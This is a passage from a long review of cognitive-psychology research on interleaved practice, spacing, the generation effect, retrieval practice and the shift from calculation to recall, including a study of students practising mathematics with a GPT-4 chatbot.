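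In all of these trials except Nemeth's, the test problems were versions of the practised ones. Solving them is near transfer, like going from 547 − 399 to 623 − 298. Remembering answers would not have helped, so the students who did better must have been better at finding or carrying out the right method.

### Harder problems in physics

Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, used tests that went further beyond the homework. They studied 350 students in two lecture sections of a physics course at the University of California, Los Angeles. For four weeks, one section had blocked homework, typically three problems in a row on each of three topics. The other had the same problems spread over several assignments, typically nine topics in each. The sections then swapped homework formats for another four weeks. Students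 had chosen their own section, but because of the swap, one section being stronger can't explain the results of both halves.

As one would expect of a desirable difficulty, the interleaved homework went worse. Students got 69% of it right in the first half of the experiment, compared with 74% for blocked homework, and 67% compared with 76% in the second half. They also thought they were learning less from it. At the end of each half, they took a surprise test, and here the order reversed:

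| | Blocked | Interleaved | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surprise test | 43% | 54% | 0.40 |
| Second surprise test | 27% | 47% | 0.91 |

Each test had three problems of a kind that had not appeared in the homework. Two combined separate topics. For example, one asked for the turning force on a loop of current inside an MRI scanner, which students could work out only by combining Faraday's law with a formula from another topic. The third used a single topic in a new situation.

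The scores included credit for recalling the right formulas as well as for the answer, and much of the improvement was in recall. On the second test, the interleaved group was ahead by 0.96 standard deviations in recalling formulas, but by only 0.40 in getting exactly the right answer. The clearest difference in correct answers was on the single-topic problem, which 16% of the blocked group and 28% of the interleaved group got right on the first test, and 18% and 34% on the second. The differences on the four combined problems were smaller, and the largest was between 5% and 13%. On one of these problems, 22% of the blocked group and 26% of the interleaved group got the exact answer, but on the other three no more than 13% of either group did. Samani and Pan therefore call the evidence for far transfer equivocal, though they note that counting only exact answers misses solutions that were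 better but still imperfect.

The improvement in recall fits poorly with the view that memory is the obstacle to general competence. Students given three similar problems in a row could reuse the formula they had just written down, while students given mixed problems had to retrieve it each time and recalled it more easily weeks later. Removing one easy source of the formula led students to store it better, much as the new theory of disuse would predict.

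The groups no longer differed significantly on the midterm exams, held three days after each surprise test. Most students had crammed in between, and the surprise test had shown them what to expect. As in Nigeria, students who had practised in blocks apparently caught up once they had a reason to study the material differently.

### Telling problems apart or spacing them out

Interleaving puts different kinds of problem side by side, which may help learners notice what distinguishes them. It also puts more time between problems of the same kind, and spaced practice improves memory even when learners have nothing to tell apart. If spacing explains the whole benefit, teachers could get the same result by keeping practice in blocks and returning to each topic later.

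Experiments with paintings have separated the two explanations best. In the standard version, by Kornell and Bjork, people saw six landscapes by each of 12 artists, some grouped by artist and some mixed, and then had to identify the painters of landscapes they had not seen before. They did better with the artists whose work they had seen mixed. Kang and Pashler later added a group that saw each artist's paintings together but with time gaps between them. That group learned less than the people who saw the paintings mixed, according to *Interleaved practice benefits implicit sequence learning and transfer* (Schorn and Knowlton, 2021), so spacing can't be the whole explanation, at least for recognizing a style.

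Brunmair and Richter (2019) looked for the same pattern in *Similarity matters*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) covering 59 papers and about 8,500 participants. They found an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations. The benefit was larger when the categories were similar to each other, and smaller when the examples within a category were similar. We would expect this if interleaving helps people find the differences between similar things, but we would have no reason to expect it from spacing alone.

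Brunmair and Richter also found that the benefit of mixed practice was 0.73 when items followed each other immediately, but only 0.22 when the gaps between them were longer. Blocked practice had the longer gaps too, so the smaller difference could just mean that spacing helped the blocked group. Kang and Pashler's results count against that explanation, because gaps did not help their blocked learners.

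In mathematics the evidence is more mixed. Taylor and Rohrer (2010) kept the spacing equal while children learned to calculate the numbers of faces, edges, corners and angles of prisms, and interleaving still helped. But Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess found their large benefit with problems that look different enough to tell apart without much practice, such as solving an equation and drawing a graph. Spacing could plausibly explain that benefit, and so could practice in connecting each kind of problem with its method. Samani and Pan note that interleaving has tended to help more in mathematics and language learning when it also spreads practice out considerably.

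In their own experiment, the interleaved students had also practised some topics up to a week more recently than the other students, which could help explain the result. Recency explains the 2020 trial less easily, because both groups there reviewed the material before the test.

Each explanation involves a different shortcut. Mixing problem types prevents students from inferring the method from the worksheet, while spacing prevents them from reusing a solution that is still fresh in their minds. Whether mixing or spacing helps more would matter to someone designing a training method that removes only one of these shortcuts, but it may not matter much in ordinary classrooms, where the two occur together.

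### When blocked practice works as well or better

The average benefit of interleaving was 0.42, but it differed greatly between materials. Brunmair and Richter found a benefit of 0.67 for paintings, 0.35 for photographs and 0.34 for mathematics, though the mathematics results varied widely between studies. They found no reliable effect for explanatory texts or tastes. For words, interleaving was worse than blocked practice by 0.39.

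In one of the word experiments, people had to discover concepts such as "is loud" or "lives underground" from lists of examples. An eagle and a rose are easy to tell apart, so comparing across concepts adds little. It is harder to find what the words under one concept have in common, and seeing them together helps. Brunmair and Richter warn that there were too few studies of words to generalize from. They are also reluctant to recommend interleaving for mathematics. That caution seems excessive after the 2020 trial, but less so after the replication.

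The case for blocking (studying one topic at a time) is strongest when the aim is to learn a general pattern that applies to cases that look quite different. Classic experiments on analogy found that people who compare several examples of one principle are more likely to extract it and use it elsewhere. Park, Varma and Varma (2023), in *The role of executive function abilities in interleaved vs. blocked learning*, cite a more recent experiment in which undergraduates learned four principles of psychology. Those who studied one principle at a time wrote better definitions. On this view, mixed practice teaches people to choose between methods but may leave them with a poorer understanding of each one.

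Park and colleagues tested mixed practice with eighth-graders learning about igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks. Some classes read a short packet that covered one type of rock at a time (blocked). Others read about the origin of all three types, then their texture, then their composition (interleaved). Of the 115 students, 94 also took the tests two weeks later. On nine true-or-false questions, the blocked group's average fell from 6.1 right on the first day to 5.2, while the interleaved group's stayed at 5.7. The groups did equally well at filling in missing words.

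The transfer test had three questions about what each rock is good for, which the packet had not covered. The blocked group averaged 1.39 correct answers and the interleaved group 1.00. The difference favours blocking but narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.058). A student guessing among the three rocks would get one question right on average, so it isn't clear that the interleaved group transferred anything. But three questions are a very small test, and a 15-minute reading packet is very different from months of homework.

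Park and colleagues also measured executive function, the set of abilities people use to control their attention. They expected interleaving to demand more of two of these abilities, switching between tasks and holding back an automatic response. In the interleaved group, people who scored higher on either ability tended to recall more of the missing words, but switching was also associated with better recall in the blocked group. The interleaved group scored much higher on both abilities, so the two groups probably differed from the start.

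In a spelling experiment, the benefit of mixed practice depended on what children already knew. Klimovich and Richter (2025), in *Spelling acquisition in children through interleaved practice*, taught 147 German third-graders confusable rules, such as when to write "i" or "ie". Each child had one blocked session and one interleaved session on different rules. Without extra help, children made about half an error less, on a scale of 24, on words they had practised in mixed order. The small difference remained eight weeks later, but it did not extend to new words that follow the same rules.

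Other children also got guidance. The computer showed them two words, such as "Spinne" (spider) and "fliegt" (flies), asked how they differed and explained the answer. In this group, children who already spelled well made 1.3 fewer errors on new words eight weeks after mixed practice than eight weeks after blocked practice. Children who spelled poorly made 1.4 more errors on new words right after mixed practice than right after blocked practice. The poor spellers' result fits the prediction of cognitive load theory that mixed practice overloads beginners.

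In the Nigerian trial, by contrast, weaker pupils gained the most. This may be because teachers demonstrated a method just before each practice session, and about half of the problems in the session used that method. These pupils may have been weak at mathematics in general but not beginners at the methods they were mixing.

### Movements, and how far the skill carries

Researchers who study movement use the term contextual interference for the same phenomenon, in which mixing tasks worsens performance during practice but improves it later. Schorn and Knowlton tested it with a task in which people press one of four keys whenever a circle on the screen lights up. The circles followed three repeating sequences of eight, but participants weren't told this. Some people practised each sequence 80 times in a row, while others practised the three in mixed order. In one of the two experiments, everyone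 got three new sequences the next day. People who had trained on mixed sequences responded faster, even if they had never noticed any sequences.

This result is useful because someone who had learned only the practised sequences would gain nothing on new ones. It also shows that the benefit doesn't depend on consciously choosing a method. One explanation is that people who switch between sequences must keep rebuilding the movement from memory, whereas people who repeat one sequence can hold it in mind. But pressing keys is a simple task, and meta-analyses of contextual interference have found smaller gains in sport and other everyday settings than in the laboratory.

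The studies differ in how far their tests went beyond what people practiced. Testing people on new words, paintings or key sequences is like giving them a practiced problem with new numbers, because the rule, artist or task stays the same.

| Transfer | What the test asked for | Did interleaving help? |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Practised types of mathematics problem (Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess; the 2020 trial; Matlen; Kremer and colleagues) | Yes, but by very different amounts, and not measurably after a year in Nigeria |
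| New numbers | New examples of learned categories (Brunmair and Richter) | Yes, about as much as for old examples |
| New numbers | New words under practised spelling rules (Klimovich and Richter) | Only for good spellers with guidance, after eight weeks |
| New numbers | New key sequences (Schorn and Knowlton) | Yes |
| New problem types | Physics topics combined or in a new situation (Samani and Pan) | Yes, more in recalling formulas than in finding the answer |
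| New problem types | Uses of rocks, when students had learned only other properties (Park and colleagues) | No; blocked practice was slightly ahead |
| New domain | Not tested | Unknown |

Even the combined physics problems came from the course the students were taking. None of these studies tested whether mixed practice in physics also made students better at another subject, such as chemistry. There is little reason to expect that it would, because the students practised recognizing when a physics formula applies and recalling it, and chemistry problems require different formulas.

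## Does producing an answer teach more than being given it?

Students doing mixed practice still have to produce every answer themselves. A teacher could instead print the answer beside each problem and ask students to study it. Psychologists have compared these two approaches since the 1970s, mostly using words as the material. People usually remember an answer better if they came up with it than if they read it, a finding called the generation effect.

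*The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) tested whether the common belief in learning by doing held for memory. In some earlier experiments, people had thought up their own words, and they may have chosen ones they would have remembered anyway. Slamecka and Graf gave both groups tasks that led to the same words. A student in one group saw a card reading "rapid–f", knew the rule was "synonym", and said "fast". A student in the other group read "rapid–fast" aloud. After 100 cards, the students had to pick each earlier word out of a set of three, and those who had produced the words recognized more of them. The result also held when the same students did both tasks, and when students had not been warned about a test.

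The benefit was mostly limited to the word the student produced. With rhymes, students who produced "cave" from "save" recognized "cave" better than students who read it, but they recognized "save" no better. In a later experiment, students saw one word of each pair and had to recall the other. Producing a word raised recall of it from 61% to 68%, while recall of the word printed on the card went from 51% to 53%. That experiment was too small to establish that the two gains differed.

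Larry Jacoby found a larger effect in the same year, according to *Larry Jacoby*, an appreciation of his early research. People who completed "foot–sh--" later recalled 57% of the words, compared with 26% for people who read "foot–shoe". Recall was only 47% when people read the full pair immediately before completing it, even though they had encountered the word twice. With the answer fresh in mind, they could complete the word without working it out, just as a child who has just heard that 4 × 6 is 24 can repeat the answer without calculating it.

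### How large is the effect, and what does it strengthen?

Bertsch, Pesta, Wiscott and McDaniel (2007) combined 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, as *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* reports. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, analysed 310 experiments and estimated how much people remembered in each condition:

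| | Read | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 48% | 58% |
| Words | 47% | 60% |
| Numbers | 39% | 60% |
| Meaningless letter strings | 44% | 44% |
| Same people read and produced | 46% | 60% |
| Different people read and produced | 50% | 57% |
| Easy to produce | 47% | 65% |
| Hard to produce | 46% | 64% |
| Test more than a day later | 44% | 61% |

Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. McCurdy and colleagues estimate that the true overall benefit could be closer to 8 percentage points than 10.

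Bertsch and colleagues found that producing words rather than reading them improved memory by 0.50 standard deviations when the same people did both, but by only 0.28 when different people did each. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had warned that experiments in which everyone does both exaggerate the benefit, because people may pay more attention to the words they produce, or recall those first and forget the others. The benefit was also smaller when people knew that a test was coming (0.32, compared with 0.65), as Schindler and Richter (2025) note in *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* Students usually know when they will be tested, so the smaller figure is more relevant to schools.

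People also gained more when they could choose freely what to produce. But they may then pick memorable words, which is the problem Slamecka and Graf designed their cards to avoid.

Harder tasks did not produce a larger benefit, and Bertsch and colleagues found larger effects for simple ones. This counts against the idea that blocking recall helps by making practice more effortful. The benefit seems to come from producing the answer rather than from struggling over it.

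A bigger difficulty is that nearly all of these experiments measured how well people remembered the item they produced, while someone trying to remove a memorized shortcut wants to weaken that memory. Numbers, the material closest to arithmetic, show one of the largest effects in the table. People who calculate an answer remember it far better than people who read it. A child who adds sixes to reach 24 is therefore also memorizing "24", and after enough practice will stop adding. To keep the child adding, the teacher will have to keep blocking recall or change the problems.

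The experiments also don't show whether producing synonyms makes a student better at finding them, because nobody tested this. Slamecka and Graf considered the possibility that a student who says "fast" when asked for a synonym learns nothing new and only retrieves a word already known.

Schindler and Richter came closer to testing understanding. In seven experiments with between 40 and 152 participants, people either read passages from psychology textbooks or put the passages' scrambled sentences in order. Earlier studies of this task had found that reordering gave a benefit of 0.77 standard deviations. Schindler and Richter found no benefit for recall in any of the seven experiments, and in four, people who only read the passages recalled more. On multiple-choice questions, each method produced better scores in one experiment, and the other experiments showed no clear difference. Results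 were much the same for questions that required an inference and questions about what the text stated.

The participants' descriptions of how they ordered the sentences suggest a reason. Some used surface cues to produce the right order, or something close to it. They looked for sentences that began with "first" or "second", or put examples last because examples usually come last. Only a few reported following the argument. Learners who have to produce an answer may not work it out the way the teacher intended.

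### Trying before being taught

Trying to produce an answer can help people learn it even when they get it wrong. *Retrieval-based learning*, a review by Karpicke (2025), describes experiments in which people saw "tide–?" and guessed the missing word before being told it was "beach". They almost always guessed wrong, but they later remembered the pair better than people who had only studied it.

Productive failure, a teaching method developed by Manu Kapur, applies a similar idea to whole lessons. Students might try to invent a measure of a footballer's consistency before learning about standard deviation. They usually fail. The teacher then compares their attempts with the standard solution and explains why it works. Students in the comparison group get the explanation before the problem.

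This work tests transfer, unlike most research on the generation effect. Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis covered 166 comparisons from 53 studies, all measuring conceptual understanding or performance on new kinds of problems. Students who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, which puts the average student who tried first ahead of about 64% of the other group. Lessons that closely followed Kapur's design had effects of up to 0.58 standard deviations.

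Pupils in second to fifth grade, however, did better when the explanation came first. The order made little difference for learning a procedure. In *Study*, a Tech & Learning article on the method, Sinha says that students can learn to calculate a standard deviation equally well either way, but that trying first helps them understand the steps and apply them to a different problem.

The average may be unreliable because Sinha and Kapur searched among papers that cited Kapur's own articles, which could have missed work by people outside that line of research. Their correction for unpublished studies also raised the estimate to 0.87. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, so 0.36 seems the safer figure.

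John Sweller predicts from cognitive load that beginners should see the solution first, and he objects to how the experiments are designed. In an interview with Lovell, he said that education researchers usually randomize properly but fail to control what differs between the groups. If one class gets group work, an engaging problem and a discussion of its own mistakes, while the other gets a lecture, the order of teaching may not explain the result. Sinha and Kapur reply that simplifying both lessons until they differ in only one respect can leave researchers comparing two poor lessons.

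Two tightly controlled experiments, in which Year 5 pupils learned about the energy efficiency of lights, favoured Sweller's side. In the first, with 64 pupils, those who got the explanation first did better on familiar problems, and the groups did equally well on transfer problems. In the second, with 71 pupils and material that required them to consider more things at once, those who got the explanation first did better on both kinds of problem. But Sinha and Kapur also found an advantage for explanation first among pupils of this age, so the two sides disagree less here than they appear to. Chen and Kalyuga (2019) suggest in a review that the best order depends on how complex the material is, what kind of knowledge it involves and how much students already know.

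It is also unclear whether failing causes the benefit. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a companion meta-analysis of 118 comparisons, found similar results whether or not students had guidance while attempting the problem. Students may benefit simply from noticing what they don't know before the teacher explains it.

The comparison with blocked recall is only partial, because these students had no stored answer to suppress and both groups eventually saw the full solution. The results support delaying an explanation for older students who know enough to make a sensible attempt, but they provide little evidence about a child who already knows both the product and how to add sixes.

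### Practising with an answer machine

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested what happens when students can get answers without working them out. They ran the experiment in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the design. Over four 90-minute sessions, students in grades 9 to 11 practised mathematics covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers, with the hints designed with teachers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

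| | Practice, compared with textbooks and notes | Exam, compared with textbooks and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The experiment clearly shows students performing better while learning less. It is stronger evidence about skill than the word experiments because students had to solve mathematics problems on their own in the exam.

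The GPT Tutor result gives less support to the view that suppression builds skill. Withholding the answers prevented almost all of the harm, but these students did no better on the exam than those who had practised with a textbook, even though they did more than twice as well during practice. However, GPT Tutor also gave hints, which may have reduced how much students had to think and so hidden a benefit of having to find the answer themselves.

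The shortcut was also on a laptop, not in memory. Students who copied an answer may never have memorized it, so the exam could not test whether a memorized answer interferes with learning. The experiment does show that an easy source of answers can displace the practice that builds skill. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4, which probably makes them more tempting to copy from.

Other research suggests that the form of the help matters. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, which tested 274 participants, those who got ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Like worked examples, these solutions included the steps, so students could learn the method from them. The comparison group also had less support than the one in Turkey, which had its notes.

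### When recall is the exercise

Many researchers recommend having students recall things as often as possible. The testing effect is the finding that people remember studied material better after trying to recall it than after studying it again. The generation effect is similar, but a student who completes "rapid–f" is producing a word they already knew rather than recalling something they have just studied.

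Karpicke describes a 2006 experiment by Roediger and Karpicke in which some students read a short text in four study periods. Others read it in one period, then spent three more writing down what they remembered without seeing it again. Five minutes later, the students who had kept reading recalled more. After a week, those who had practised recall remembered more, as one would expect of a desirable difficulty. The effect also holds in classrooms. Kubik (2021) cites an analysis of 52 classroom studies in which students who had practised recall were 2.5 times more likely to pass.

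If the aim is to remember a formula, recalling it is the right exercise, so preventing recall can't always help learning. Preventing recall makes sense only where recall replaces the step that the student is supposed to practise.

Karpicke concludes that practising recall also improves meaningful learning of complex material. Hendrick's *Rethinking Retrieval Practice* reports a 2026 classroom experiment that found no such benefit. Ophuis-Cox, Catrysse and Camp taught Dutch fourth-graders in seven classes the rules for spelling verbs. All the pupils studied worked examples, and some also practised recalling the rules in three sessions over a week, checking them each time against a correct version on the board. A week later, the pupils who had practised recall remembered about 88% of the rules, compared with about 43% for the others. But when they had to spell verbs in sentences, they got 53%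 right and the others got 57%, a difference small enough to be chance.

In a second 2026 study, by Gupta, Pan and Rickard, undergraduates learned pairs of words and had to recall those pairs in a final test. Practising recall helped, though by about 26% less when the two words were closely related in meaning. Hendrick presents the study as another case of better memory without better application, but it doesn't quite show that, because the students had no new task in which to apply what they had learned.

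One assumption behind blocking recall is that a learner who has to retrieve a method will get better at using it. The Dutch pupils retrieved the method repeatedly and remembered it twice as well, but they used it no better. However, they had recited the rules, whereas a child who adds sixes carries out the method. Hendrick concludes that pupils who need to apply a rule must eventually practise applying it.

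Ophuis-Cox and colleagues suggest that the pupils ran out of working memory. To spell a Dutch verb, a child has to find it in the sentence, work out its tense and subject, choose a rule and apply it. On this explanation, pupils who could recite the correct rule still needed effort to recall it, which left too little attention for the other steps, so they fell back on a memorized shortcut and wrote the most familiar ending.

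## Does practice with recall prevented strengthen the method?

A child who isn't allowed to answer 4 × 6 from memory and has to add up sixes is using the method, unlike the Dutch pupils who recited spelling rules. The method might well improve with use. If practice makes the adding more efficient, the child will also get better at 14 × 6. But practice might only help the child memorize more answers, without improving the adding.

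### A race between calculation and recall

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argued that much of what looks like growing skill is an accumulation of remembered answers. In this theory, people start with a general method that is slow but works. Each time they attend to a problem, they store a separate record of it and its answer, called an instance, and retrieve the instances they already have, whether or not they mean to. The method and the retrieval run at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer.

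The method takes as long as it ever did, but each encounter with a problem adds an instance, which raises the chance that at least one will be recalled quickly. Suppose counting out an answer always takes 2 seconds, while each instance has a one-in-four chance of being recalled in 1 second and otherwise takes 3. After N encounters, the chance that recall is faster than counting is 1 − 0.75^N, because counting is faster only if all N instances are slow.

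| Earlier encounters with the problem | Chance that recall wins | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 seconds |
| 1 | 25% | 1.75 seconds |
| 2 | 44% | 1.56 seconds |
| 5 | 76% | 1.24 seconds |
| 10 | 94% | 1.06 seconds |

After ten encounters with a problem, this person answers it almost twice as fast but is no better at counting. They have no stored instances of a new problem, so it still takes them 2 seconds, however many other problems they have practised. Logan simulated similar races between the method and memory, using a range of speeds for each. On average, the method won only 21% of races after 16 presentations and 16% after 32.

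The gains shrink as practice goes on, because the fastest of ten instances is harder to beat than the fastest of two. Logan showed that the time at the Nth presentation should be approximately a + bN^−c, where a is the fastest time possible, b is the largest possible gain and c sets how quickly the time falls. In one experiment, people judged whether strings of four letters were English words. For words that kept reappearing, the best-fitting curve was 485 + 101N^−0.749 milliseconds, which gives 586 milliseconds at the first presentation and about 498 at the sixteenth. People got only slightly faster at judging new words over the same period.

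Taken strictly, Logan's theory gives a teacher no reason to block recall. In this theory, practice doesn't change the method, so a child who has added sixes a hundred times is no better at working out the sum than before. Blocking recall wouldn't stop the child from memorizing either, since attending to the problem is enough to store the answer. Logan allows that a method might speed up with practice, but suggests that recall could still overtake it.

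### Arithmetic with letters

Adults already know their multiplication tables, so it is hard to observe them switching from calculation to recall. Logan and Klapp therefore used arithmetic that nobody has memorized. In alphabet arithmetic, A + 2 = C because C is two letters after A. Participants judged whether equations like this were true. At first they counted through the alphabet, and each extra step typically took 400 to 500 milliseconds.

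Each person practised 80 equations over 12 sessions, seeing each equation 72 times. The equations used ten letters from one half of the alphabet. By the end, adding 5 took hardly longer than adding 2, as one would expect if people were remembering the answers. Several people deliberately memorised the hardest equations by making up memory aids. Logan, as a trial participant, remembered A + 5 = F as the psychologist A. F. Sanders.

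In a thirteenth session, the same people got letters from the other half of the alphabet. They slowed down a lot. Each extra step again took about 400 milliseconds, so after 5,760 trials they were counting at close to a beginner's speed.

This is good evidence that repeating problems mostly teaches people those problems, but weaker evidence that practice can't improve counting, because these people probably weren't counting for much of the training. Someone who counts for the first few sessions and then recalls the answers for the rest has counted on far fewer than 5,760 trials. To find out whether counting improves, an experimenter has to test people on new problems while they are still counting in training.

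Two later experiments at the University of Saskatchewan did this, with 48 people in each. Participants practised ten alphabet problems only six times each, and their times showed that they were still mostly counting. After practising B + 5, which means counting through C, D, E, F and G, they got new problems in the same stretch of the alphabet, such as B + 3 and D + 3. In the first experiment, they solved problems like B + 3 about 280 milliseconds faster than comparable problems from an unpractised stretch. They were not reliably faster at problems like D + 3, which start partway through the practised stretch.

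The second experiment made recall harder by having people count backwards by threes for ten seconds after every round, which should have cleared recent answers from working memory. The benefit was now about 410 milliseconds for problems like B + 3 and 190 milliseconds for problems like D + 3. The increase is small enough to be chance, and different people took part in the two experiments, but an increase is what we would expect if hindering recall made people count more and so improved their counting.

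So counting can improve with use, contrary to the strict version of Logan's theory. The comparison was with problems from other parts of the alphabet, so it shows that people got faster at counting through the particular letters they had practiced. Getting better at counting in general would have helped on the comparison problems too, so this comparison couldn't detect it. The advantage was gone by the second round of testing, when people saw the comparison problems again and got faster at them.

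The same laboratory found no such benefit for ordinary addition, which most adults seem to do from memory. In three experiments with 172 adults, people who had just practised a sum such as 6 + 3 were no faster or slower on 6 + 1. They were 33 milliseconds faster when the same sums were repeated. Practice helped with new problems when people were counting, but it helped only with repeated problems when they were probably recalling the answers.

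Not all tasks behave like alphabet arithmetic. In *The Specificity of Skill Acquisition*, Darlaston-Jones notes that practice at reading reversed text helped only with the practised items, practice at syllogisms also helped with new ones, and practice at algebra produced both kinds of gain. Gains should be more general where the steps are hard to learn or the answers are hard to memorize. Most adults can already recite the alphabet fluently, so they have little left to learn about counting through it.

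### Can people hold recall back?

If recall and calculation race each other, with both starting every time, a child who blurts out "24" has also begun to add the sixes, and so gets at least some practice at the method. If the child chooses between the two at the start, recalling the answer gives no practice at the method, so blocking recall makes much more sense.

Bajic and Rickard (2011), in *Toward a generalized theory of the shift to retrieval*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs that favours the view that people choose between counting and recall. People saw a number, such as 21, and counted upwards from it, pressing the space bar at each count, until the computer told them to stop. They then said the number they had reached. For 21 this was always 32, so after a while they could recall the answer instead of counting.

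If people had been counting and trying to recall the answer at the same time, they should have made at least one count on about 86% of the early trials on which they recalled the answer. They did so on only about 10%. They also became slower to start counting in the trials just before they first recalled an answer correctly, by more than 800 milliseconds on the last of those trials. They had apparently tried to remember the answer, failed or lost confidence, and then counted. Bajic and Rickard think that counting and recalling an answer both require retrieval from long-term memory, and that people can do only one such retrieval at a time.

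In Bajic and Rickard's 2011 experiment, the slow method was tapping a key until the answer appeared, which requires almost no memory. People still hesitated before tapping, but more briefly. Bajic and Rickard conclude that neither a race nor a simple choice explains every task. For mental arithmetic, however, the evidence for a choice is strong.

If recalling an answer is a choice, people can presumably choose not to do it. Some older adults keep calculating the answers to alphabet problems even after long practice, perhaps because they value accuracy over speed. In 2011, Wilkins and Rawson studied the control of retrieval during practice, which is probably the closest research on people has come to training a language model with its stored answers suppressed. But showing that people can avoid recall doesn't show that avoiding it improves their method.

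Instructions may have less influence than one would think. In *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, Speelman and Shadbolt (2018) had 34 people count dots on a screen in six patterns, each shown 90 times. Half knew in advance that the patterns would repeat, which might have prompted them to memorize the totals early. Average times fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 seconds over the session, and the informed group did not improve significantly faster than the other. With 17 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and nobody asked participants to avoid remembering.

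People may go on storing memories even when they don't use them. In another of Logan's experiments, some people always judged whether a string of letters was a word. Others alternated between judging that and judging whether they could pronounce it, so remembering their last answer to a string didn't help. The people who alternated gained less speed from seeing a string repeatedly, but they were just as accurate as the others when Logan later asked how often each string had appeared.

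### Delaying recall makes it stronger

A teacher can also delay recall without forbidding it, by leaving more time before repeating a problem. Rickard, Lau and Pashler (2008), in *Spacing and the transition from calculation to retrieval*, tried this with 24 multiplications such as 6 × 18, which few adults know by heart. Each participant practised half of the problems in sets of three, completing each set 15 times before starting the next. They practised the other half as a single set of twelve, also 15 times. In the sets of three, participants had often last given the answer to a problem only a few seconds earlier.

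During practice, people got faster much sooner on the sets of three than on the set of twelve, and they made fewer errors (5.5% compared with 9.6%). The larger set was a desirable difficulty, because a week later people were faster on its problems and got 6.4% of them wrong, compared with 8.1% of the problems from the sets of three.

In a second experiment, with 22 people, Rickard and colleagues asked after each answer whether the person had calculated or remembered it. By the end of two practice sessions, people were remembering most answers from the small sets but only about half of those from the large one. On the later test, they remembered more answers from the large set.

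Although people had to calculate for longer when practising with the large set, the benefit came mainly from recall rather than from better calculation. Among the 17 people who used both methods for both kinds of problem, the average time was about 2.4 seconds on problems from the large set and 2.8 on the others. The difference was no longer significant when Rickard and colleagues compared calculated answers only with other calculated answers, and remembered answers only with other remembered ones. Practising with the large set had mostly given people more lasting memories of the products, as the theory of storage and retrieval strength would predict.

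Making an answer harder to recall during practice led people to store it better and rely on it more later, which is the opposite of what someone trying to get rid of a memorized shortcut wants.

The experiment couldn't have detected a stronger method anyway. Each person practised both kinds of set and multiplied in the same way for both, so any general improvement in multiplying would have helped equally with all 24 problems. People's times on the first round of each set, when they hadn't yet practised its problems, hint at such an improvement. They took an average of 4.6 seconds for the first set of three, 4.3 for the second, 4.1 for the third and 4.2 for the fourth. They seem to have become about a tenth faster at multiplying in general, and then stopped improving.

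*Memory for Arithmetic Facts Learned by Rote Memorization Versus via Algorithmic Computation* (Bernett, 2021) compared undergraduates who calculated answers with undergraduates who never did. Both groups learned six invented facts, such as 8 # 3 = 134. One group learned the rule behind the facts and had to work out each answer. The rule was to add the two numbers, multiply the sum by 10, and then add the product of the two numbers: (8 + 3) × 10 + 8 × 3 = 134. The other group didn't know there was a rule and memorized the facts as if from flashcards.

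On a timed recall test straight after practice, the memorizers consistently did better. The generation effect would suggest the opposite, but working out 134 takes four operations and leaves less time for going over the answer. In later studies, Bernett found signs that calculating might still help in the long run. People who know the rule can work out a fact they have forgotten, and seeing the answer again helps them recall it next time. Memorizers could also keep the facts for a long time if they practised often enough to forget little in between.

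Calculation and memory therefore supported each other in this case. Unlike the memorizers, the students who knew the rule could also have worked out 8 # 7. But that was because Bernett had taught them the rule, and the studies don't show that using it repeatedly made them any better at applying it.

### When a remembered solution gets in the way

In all of these experiments, the remembered answer was right. Blocking it took extra time, and the question was whether the added calculation helped enough to justify that time. But people sometimes remember a solution that is wrong or needlessly long, and it stops them from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

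Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942, using problems about imaginary water jars. In one problem, people had to measure out 100 units with jars that held 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people several problems with this same solution, then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The same method works, but it is much simpler to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3.

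Most people who had practised the recipe kept using it, while most people who hadn't practised it found the short solution. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the recipe fails and only 28 − 3 works. Many of the practised group couldn't solve this problem, but the others had little trouble with it. Luchins's practice problems could all be solved by the same method, like the problems on a blocked worksheet.

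Experts also miss better solutions when they see a familiar one. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate and a less familiar, shorter one, and asked for the shortest. Many players found only the familiar solution, though players of the same strength could find the shorter one when a small change to the position ruled out the familiar one. The players said they were looking for something shorter, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they already had.

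A single familiar solution reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. This supports Karpathy's suspicion that knowledge can get in the way of thinking, at least when a remembered pattern fits the problem just well enough to be tempting. But the strongest players were the least affected, and they presumably had the most patterns in memory. If stored patterns were generally harmful, those players should have been affected most.

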